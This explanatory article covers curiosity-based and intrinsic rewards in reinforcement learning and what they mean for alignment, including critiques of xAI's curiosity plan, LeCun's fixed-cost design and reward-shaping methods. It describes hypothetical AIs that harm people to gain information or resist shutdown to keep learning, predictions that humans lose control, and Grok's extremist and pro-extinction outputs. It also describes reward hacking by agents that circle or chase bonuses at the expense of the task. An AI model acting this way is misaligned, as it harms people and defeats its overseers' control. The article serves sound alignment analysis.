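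1. A company can build an AI whose overriding aim is to understand the universe.
2. Such an AI will favour whatever is more interesting.
3. A world with people is more interesting than the same world without them.
4. No other use of the resources that people need would be more interesting still.
5. People are most interesting when they are free and doing well.

If the fourth premise is false, the AI may replace people with something else. If the fifth is false, it may keep people in conditions nobody would choose.

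Musk preferred this plan to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", named after the evil counterpart of the video game character Luigi. This is the idea that an AI trained towards a goal also learns what the opposite goal is, and that a small disturbance could make it switch to that goal. The blogger Scott Alexander replied a few days after the launch in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), published on Astral Codex Ten. He sympathised with the worry about imposing one culture's values, but saw little evidence for the Waluigi effect. He argued that if it were real, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer boring moon dust to cities.

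Alexander's main objection is that scientists are curious about fruit flies but usually harm the ones they study. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation, or decide that intelligent lizards would be more interesting. Even if it began by studying human flourishing, it would eventually learn enough and move on, just as scientists who built a colony of contented rats went back to less pleasant experiments.

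The formula for information gain supports him on the fifth premise, because it contains no term for how the agent obtains its information. Suppose an agent thinks a chemical is equally likely to be deadly or harmless to people. It would gain 1 bit by putting the chemical in a village's water supply, whereas it would learn nothing about the chemical by leaving people alone. Human researchers avoid experiments like this because they care about more than finding the answer.

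#### The defence

In February 2026, Musk defended the argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel objected that people might be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would allow only a tiny increase in the number of nearly identical robots, while the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He also pointed out that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected areas for them.

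This is a reasonable case against destroying humanity for a small gain, since the loss would be permanent. It doesn't show how many people the AI would keep, or how they would live. Humans decide where a chimpanzee reserve ends, and scientists have kept other chimpanzees in laboratories. Patel also suggested that the AI could fill the galaxy with a million different kinds of robot and leave people on Earth, which would satisfy its interest in variety without giving humanity much of a future.

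If supporting humanity takes 1% of an AI's energy and supplies 5% of what it learns in a year, the AI has a good reason to keep people. But if people supply only 0.1% after a thousand years of study, the AI would learn about ten times as much by using that energy elsewhere. Musk can reply that people keep changing, so there will always be more to find out, but whether this helps depends on what the AI counts as knowledge. An AI rewarded for surprisal may stay interested in unpredictable people, but it will be at least as interested in a machine that produces random noise. Rewarding information gain instead makes the AI ignore noise, but it then loses interest in people as it learns how they work.

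Musk does not rely on curiosity alone. He told Patel that he would tell Grok, xAI's language model, not to forget to "expand human consciousness". That instruction adds a concern for people, which his original argument was supposed to derive from the aim of understanding the universe. He also said that his predictions were probabilities rather than certainties, and that trying was better than not trying.

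### Instruments, survival and shutdown

Gaining knowledge usually requires equipment. Ring and Orseau's agent cares only about how much it will know at a set time in the future. If that time is distant, its best plan may be to spend the early years acquiring energy, computers and laboratories, and to learn very little until they are ready. Alexander imagines a curious superintelligence dismantling the Earth to build a particle accelerator. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about an AI that values truth above all, arguing that happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

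The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. An AI with more energy than it can use would gain little from taking what people need, and nobody has shown how much new information a human society produces per unit of energy. Still, the proposal's defenders are the ones who need the comparison to favour humanity, both now and in the future.

Keeping control of the agent is a more direct problem. An agent that is switched off makes no observations, so for the agent, a shutdown resembles the inescapable traps that the 2013 agent avoids. Avoiding such traps makes this agent a good explorer, but it would also give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. It would keep its options open in order to learn, while the empowerment-driven agents described earlier did so as an end in itself, but an operator trying to shut them down might see the same behavior from both.

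Alexander concludes that Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it began to dissect people, but he could not take back a decision to make an AI curious from the start.

### Can anyone build one?

Alexander also doubts the first premise. Developers reward behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that seems curious because it uncovers lost cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons may have learned to maximise the share of objects in the solar system whose position it knows. It could later find that an empty solar system is the easiest to know completely. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate its picture of the world.

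Grok provides some evidence of this difficulty, though it concerns truth-seeking rather than curiosity. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, when xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, it called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. A language model's assurances don't settle the question either. *What Grok and Claude Have to Say about the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus, reports that in September 2026 Grok said its goals worked better with a thriving humanity. When asked to argue against this, it called human extinction "the optimal path". These answers show that Grok can argue either side, but not what a more capable system would do.

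xAI's own safety documents place little weight on curiosity. xAI (2025), in its *Risk Management Framework*, proposes to limit the risk of losing control by training models to be honest and to follow a ranking of whose instructions take priority. It tests them for flattery and for lying under pressure. To release a model, the company requires it to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on the lying test, which is not a demanding limit for a maximally truth-seeking AI.

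xAI's framework, which took effect in June 2026, gives the company's mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". To keep control, xAI (2026) relies on human oversight that can scale with its models, training against deception and flattery, and tests in closed environments. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Four months before the framework took effect, Musk told Patel that people would not be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Știrile ProTV reported in *Elon Musk, predicție sumbră despre inteligența artificială* (2026) that he repeated the prediction to the staff of Cursor, a company he had just bought. xAI's published measures are therefore meant to preserve control that Musk expects people to lose, and his argument from interest applies to what happens after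 they lose it.

### Costs that the agent cannot change

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design in 2022 that doesn't expect good behaviour to follow from curiosity. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he describes an agent that acts to reduce a cost:

1. The agent considers a sequence of actions.
2. Its world model predicts what would follow.
3. A cost module scores the predicted results.
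4. The agent adjusts the sequence until it finds one with a low cost, and then begins to carry it out.

The cost has two parts. One is a critic that learns to forecast future costs, much as a value function forecasts future rewards. The other is the intrinsic cost, which designers set and the agent's learning cannot change. It can represent damage or a low battery, for example, and designers can add terms that encourage exploration or discourage harm to people. LeCun calls these costs intrinsic because they are built in, but by Aubret and colleagues' criterion, a fixed cost is extrinsic.

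Suppose the agent gains 1 point for each bit it expects to learn and loses 100 points for each person it expects to harm. An experiment that harms one person and yields 1 bit scores −99, so the agent does nothing, which scores 0. If the experiment yielded 200 bits, it would score 100 and the agent would go ahead. To rule out such trades, the designer has to prohibit harm no matter how much the agent would learn. LeCun's later statements point in this direction. He describes systems that can act only to achieve objectives people give them, subject to guardrails, and in 2025 he named submission to humans and empathy among the guardrails he would build in.

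The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book objects that LeCun's plan gives few specifics, and that companies can no more make an AI care about guardrails than make it care about a wonderful future. The second objection is stronger against today's language models, whose behaviour comes from training, than against a cost that a planner must calculate before it acts. LeCun said in 2023 that there was no direct way to make current systems satisfy particular objectives, and that nobody would give such systems agency. The supplement says companies are already giving them agency.

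A fixed cost for causing harm works only if the agent can recognise harm. Designers can wire a battery gauge directly to the cost module, but no gauge measures whether an experiment injures someone or whether a person has freely agreed to it. The agent would have to judge both from its learned world model, and if that model fails to detect an injury, the guardrail adds no cost, even if the agent can't alter the guardrail itself.

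## How self-generated rewards differ from a fixed external objective

In LeCun's design, the built-in cost of a given outcome stays the same as the agent learns, but most rewards that agents compute for themselves change. The counting bonus for a room, for example, shrinks with every visit. These changes make it harder to prove what the agent will end up doing and to tell from its reward whether it is doing well.

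### The same event, a different reward

Most machine learning programs minimise a loss that depends only on the program's parameters and the data. Suppose a program classifies photographs and gives the correct label a probability of 0.8. The usual loss is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. It is the same whenever the program has these parameters and is given this photograph, whether in the first hour of training or a year later. A fixed extrinsic reward is constant in the same way. For example, a coin in a video game is worth the same number of points every time.

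Many intrinsic rewards depend on two further things:

r = g(s, a, s′, h, m)

In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, a reward depends only on a single step, meaning the state, the action and the next state. An intrinsic reward can also depend on the agent's history and on whatever it has learned so far, such as its world model. Suppose we save a game-playing agent's policy on the first day, restore it on the hundredth and have it repeat the same moves. Its score will be the same, but its novelty bonus will be smaller, because the agent's counts of visited states still include everything it did in between. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) notes that almost no intrinsic reward in the literature fits the standard theory.

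The agent's value estimates therefore lag behind the falling bonus. If it estimates a room's value by averaging the bonuses it has received there, its estimate after four visits is 0.70, but the fifth visit brings a bonus of only 0.45.

Self-generated rewards also create a feedback loop. Every reinforcement learning agent influences which data it collects, but with a fixed reward, the data don't change how much reward an event earns. A curious agent's data change its world model, which changes its rewards. Those rewards then change its policy, which affects the data it collects next.

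### The signals compared

The table compares the main signals. The third column shows whether the reward for the same event can change after the agent has learned or done something else.

| Signal | What it measures | Depends on the learner? | Fades? | What a later task gains | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched-for reward (foragers) | Events that went with high fitness in earlier lifetimes | Partly | No | Suitable habits, such as opening boxes | Doesn't suit other kinds of environment |
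| Prediction error (game-playing agents) | How wrong the world model was | Yes | Yes, except for random events | Control of a paddle or character | Noisy TV problem |
| Learning progress (robot dog) | How fast predictions or abilities improve | Yes | Yes | Abilities learned roughly from easy to hard | Too slow or noisy to detect small gains |
| Empowerment (block-world agents) | How much the agent's actions can determine what it observes | Only through its world model | No | Access to many situations | Keeps options open without using them |
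| Recognisable skills (simulated robots) | How easily a second network can tell which code the agent is following | Yes | No, it grows | Behaviours to choose from | Skills that differ only trivially |
| Self-certainty (language models) | How peaked the model's predictions are | Yes | No, it grows | Better-presented answers at first | Confidence rises while accuracy falls |
| Information gain (knowledge-seeking agents) | How much the agent's beliefs change | Yes | Yes | An accurate world model | Ignores harm done to get information |

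Most of the agents in "Language-model agents that must choose what to investigate" have no row because they computed no reward.

Rewards based on prediction error, learning progress and information gain differ most clearly from a fixed objective, because an event the agent has understood brings little or no reward when it happens again. Rewards for skills and self-certainty also depend on a changing network, but they increase as the network learns. For example, a language model that trains on its own confidence becomes more confident, so the same answer receives a higher reward than before.

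Empowerment differs only partly from a fixed external objective. The agent has the same empowerment each time it visits a given place, and only its estimate of that empowerment changes as its world model improves.

Some of the rewards found by search are fixed, while others depend on the agent's past behavior. In the boxes experiment, the reward was a list of seven numbers that stayed the same throughout the animal's life, so it was as stable as the scoring rules of a game. The bird's bonus for neglected actions depended on what the bird had done. Singh and colleagues point out that it was therefore not a stationary function of the state of the outside world, but the bonus never faded permanently.

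### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who adds a bonus to a task's reward will want to know whether the bonus changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that never does. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

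whenever it moves from s to s′. The agent thus gains reward for moving to a higher potential and loses it for moving to a lower one. The theorem has two parts. Adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged for any choice of potentials. And unless one assumes more about the environment, any other added reward may make a worse policy look best.

An agent walking repeatedly around a circle of four rooms illustrates how a potential-based reward differs from a novelty bonus. The rooms have potentials of 0, 2, 5 and 3, and γ = 1. The agent also receives a counting bonus of 1/√n when it enters a room for the nth time.

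| Move | Shaping reward | Novelty, lap 1 | Novelty, lap 2 | Novelty, lap 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First room to second | +2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Second to third | +3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Third to fourth | −2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Fourth back to first | −3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.1 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 0.4 |

The shaping rewards cancel out over each lap, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. The novelty bonus shrinks with each lap but still adds up to about 74 points over a hundred laps. If there is a goal elsewhere, an agent with the novelty bonus gets more total reward by circling before it goes to the goal, because with γ = 1 the delay does not reduce the goal's reward.

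The loop also shows why a bonus for progress can go wrong. If the designer rewarded the two upward moves but forgot to penalize the two downward ones, the agent could circle indefinitely and gain 5 points each lap. Forbes and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal, rode in small circles and never reached it. They also mention a soccer robot, rewarded for touching the ball, that stood next to it and vibrated.

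With a discount factor below 1, the proof uses the same cancellation. The shaping rewards from state s₀ onwards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first. The value of every action in a state therefore falls by the same amount, the potential of that state. If going left was worth 5 and going right 7, and the state's potential is 4, they are now worth 1 and 3, and going right is still best. In a task that ends, the potential of the last state is left over. The agent could influence this by choosing where to end, so the designer has to set the final potential to zero.

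Good potentials can make learning much faster. In the row of 20 locked doors from the first section, suppose the potential rises by 0.05 with each door the agent passes. The agent then earns 0.05 at each new door and loses everything it has earned in that attempt if it chooses wrong. A Q-learning agent can learn the right choice at the first door after trying both options, then do the same at the second door, and so on. But the designer had to know that passing doors leads to the reward. Counting and curiosity don't require this knowledge, which is why designers use them even though they lack the guarantee.

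### When a change of behaviour is the purpose

Singh and colleagues considered this guarantee a limitation. In the foraging experiments ("Simulated foragers that do better when rewarded for more than food"), they wanted a reward that made the animals behave differently from animals rewarded only for eating, which shaping can't do in the long run.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a Q-learning agent with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. Shaping therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience gradually overwrites. In the experiment where food appeared only halfway through life, the animals had 10,000 steps to learn that opening boxes brought no food. A shaping reward for opening boxes would have helped only if its effect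 had lasted until the food arrived.

Their more basic objection is that a limited agent may never reach the best policy, so a guarantee about that policy is of little use to it. Zheng and colleagues make the same argument for agents with limited memory, data or computing time.

A 2012 proof described by Forbes and colleagues weakens part of this argument. It shows that potentials can also change over time without affecting the best policy, and that shaping with changing potentials is not equivalent to choosing starting values, so its influence can last longer. But it still can't make a different policy optimal, as the bird with the faulty world model needed.

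Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook advises designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues accept this as a warning to designers who write rewards by hand. Their own rewards did contain knowledge about how to find food, but only after a search had tested thousands of alternatives against the designer's objective. A designer who invents a novelty bonus without this test can't be sure that it serves the objective.

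### Paying back the bonus

Some later methods try to keep the benefit of a novelty bonus without changing the goal. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias, 2024) turns an existing intrinsic reward into a shaping reward. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, and at the last step of the episode the program subtracts them all, adjusted for the discount.

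In the longer paper, Forbes and colleagues generalise this so that the program can take back each bonus after a fixed delay. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of two steps, the program gives a bonus of 1 and subtracts 1/0.9² ≈ 1.23 two steps later. Discounted to the time of the bonus, that deduction is exactly 1, so any further bonus has a total value of zero. The agent still faces deductions for earlier bonuses, but its current actions can't change them, so the best policy stays the same.

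The proof requires that the bonus for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Prediction error and random network distillation meet this condition, but most empowerment rewards don't, because they depend on actions the agent could take later.

A bonus with a total value of zero can still help because the agent receives it first and takes a while to learn that it will later be subtracted. In the meantime, the bonus leads the agent to new places, where it may find the task's reward. An agent that accounted for the subtraction from the start would ignore the bonus.

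Forbes and colleagues tested this in a small simulated building where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. The novelty bonus was 0.02 for the first step on a square, half that for the second, a third of the original amount for the third, and so on. The counts reset each episode.

This bonus makes it worthwhile for the agents to delay reaching the goal. With their discount factor of 0.995, a one-step delay reduces the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, while staying on a new square earns 0.01 for the second step and about 0.007 for the third. The table shows what the agents did after up to ten million steps of training.

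| Reward | Average steps to finish | Steps of training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | Never learned the task | – |
| Goal plus novelty bonus | 60.5 | 2.9 million |
| Bonus paid back at the end of the episode | 51.8 | 1.7 million |
| Bonus paid back after ten steps | 37.1 | 1.5 million |
| Bonus paid back after one step | 36.3 | 2.6 million |

The agent needed the bonus to learn the task, but the bonus also made it take about two thirds longer than necessary to complete it. Subtracting the bonus ten steps later removed nearly all of the delay, and the agent also learned faster.

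The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. The agent whose bonus was deducted at the end of the episode still took 51.8 steps, presumably because it hadn't fully learned about a deduction so far in the future. For the results in the table, the researchers also subtracted the average bonus at every step. Without this, the agents whose bonus was deducted after one step or at the end of the episode never learned the task at this setting. When the deduction comes at the end, the agent loses so much reward at the last step that it can at first learn to avoid the later parts of the building, where the goal is.

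### Putting the task first

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, leave the intrinsic bonus unchanged and adjust the weight of the task reward. They aim to maximise the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward, but only among policies that earn as much extrinsic reward as possible. Singh and colleagues mention a similar idea by Uchibe and Doya, who maximised intrinsic rewards subject to constraints on extrinsic rewards.

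Nobody knows in advance how much extrinsic reward is possible, so the method, EIPO, estimates it during training:

1. One policy learns from the task's reward alone.
2. A second policy learns from (1 + w) · r_extrinsic + r_intrinsic, where w is a weight that changes during training.
3. The program compares how much extrinsic reward the two policies earn. If the second policy earns less, w goes up, and if it earns more, w goes down.

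Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a simple maze. The goal was at the top, and a corridor at the bottom contained red dots that moved to new random positions in every episode, so they stayed novel. An agent with an ordinary novelty bonus was distracted by the dots and did worse than an agent without one. An agent trained with EIPO did better than both. The weight EIPO gave the task reward fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the goal.

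They then trained agents on 61 Atari games. Agents with random network distillation added in the usual way had a 0.49 probability of outscoring agents trained on the game's score alone, no better than chance. This agrees with what Ali Taïga and colleagues found ("Game-playing agents trained on curiosity alone"), that novelty bonuses help in some games and do as much harm in others. With EIPO, the probability rose to 0.65. EIPO also scored about as well as the ordinary bonus on the games where that bonus helps, so its gains on easy games did not come with losses on hard ones.

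Tuning a fixed weight on the exploration bonus for each game did not match the performance of Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). In the few games where researchers tried this, a weight that made the bonus similar in size to the game's own reward improved results in one game and worsened them in another. Gradually reducing the bonus worked better than keeping it constant, but EIPO did better still, partly because some games required more exploration late in training.

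EIPO's guarantee is weaker in practice than in its formula, because the program compares the second policy with the best task-only policy it has found so far. If that task-only policy earns no task reward, the second policy satisfies the constraint no matter how much the intrinsic reward distracts it from the task. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with curiosity based on inverse-dynamics features.

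### Is the difference deep?

One can argue that these rewards are also fixed objectives, because the formula 1/√n never changes. If the state includes the number of earlier visits, then entering the hall for the third time always earns 0.58, just as collecting a coin always earns the same points. The same is true of prediction error if the state includes all the world model's parameters. A person also chose the formula, usually because it had improved scores on some tasks.

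Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories. If these preferences satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice, each history has a utility, and one can always define a reward as the amount by which the latest event raises that utility, though this reward may depend on the entire history.

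For a reward that depends only on the latest event, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. Adding the same event to the beginning of two histories may shrink the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends on that event, but it must not change the preference in any other way.

A preference for novelty violates this axiom. At the start, visiting the kitchen or the hall is equally good, since each earns 1. If the agent visits the kitchen first, a second kitchen visit brings the total to 1.71, while a visit to the hall brings it to 2. The difference was zero before, and multiplying zero by any factor can't give 0.29. A reward that depends only on the current room therefore can't express a preference for novelty, but one that also depends on the record of visits can.

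The longer record solves the problem in theory but makes learning harder. Visit counts only go up, so an agent whose state includes them is never in the same state twice and has to estimate a state's value from similar ones. Self-generated rewards also make progress harder to judge. When a fixed loss falls on new data, the program is getting better at what the loss measures. A curious agent's reward may fall because the agent has learned everything or because it is stuck, and may stay high because it is making discoveries or because it is watching random noise.

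Bowling and colleagues also distinguish two cases that the word "goal" tends to merge. In the "subjective" case, the agent has the preferences and can calculate the reward from what it observes. In the "objective" case, a designer has the preferences, may observe more than the agent does, and sends it a reward. Their theorem applies to both cases and shows when a reward can express someone's preferences.

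A novelty bonus usually doesn't express anyone's preferences. The designer wants the agent to fetch the key or eat the worm, and adds the bonus because the agent learns badly without it. A reward that expresses the designer's objective is therefore not necessarily the one the agent should learn from. In the foraging experiments, a reward could obviously express the objective, but the results showed that the agent should not learn from that reward.

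Bowling and colleagues also help explain why mixing the rewards is difficult. They show that goals with constraints can violate the axioms of rational choice, in which case no single reward expresses them. Chen and colleagues' goal is of this type. Their constraint allows no loss at the task, but with any fixed weight on novelty, enough novelty can make up for a small loss.

The formal difference between self-generated rewards and a fixed external objective is superficial. The gap between the reward an agent learns from and the objective its designer cares about matters more, and it also exists for fixed rewards, as the example of the cyclist riding in circles shows.

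### Surrogates that outlive their usefulness

For alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, the main risk is that an agent keeps pursuing a surrogate reward after that reward has stopped serving the designer's objective. The key-and-door experiment measures this directly. Early in training, the agent learned only because of the bonus, but after it had learned the task, it kept collecting bonuses even though this hurt its performance on the task.

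Language models have shown a more severe version of this problem (see "Language models rewarded for their own confidence"). In one run, confidence kept rising while accuracy fell to zero. The foraging experiments had an outer search that discarded rewards that led animals to play at the expense of eating, but the language models had no such search.

A reward that fades should limit the damage, which is why Barto and Şimşek recommended one. But whether a reward fades depends on the details. The bonus in the building didn't shrink over the agent's lifetime because the counts restarted with each episode. The novelty bonus didn't fade because the red dots kept moving. Self-certainty and empowerment don't fade even in principle, so an agent that has learned everything useful from them still has the same incentive to continue.

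Both remedies also depend on an extrinsic reward that the designer can write down and measure. Forbes and colleagues state this as a condition of their work, and EIPO needs that reward to set its weight. If the reward leaves out something the designer cares about, the remedies preserve the wrong goal. The guarantee in the 2024 papers covers only an agent that has reached an optimal policy, so it doesn't rule out harm while the agent is still learning. In a reward-free phase, or when a language model practises on problems without solutions, there is no extrinsic reward to protect, so somebody has to check the agent's behaviour in another way to find out when the surrogate has stopped helping.
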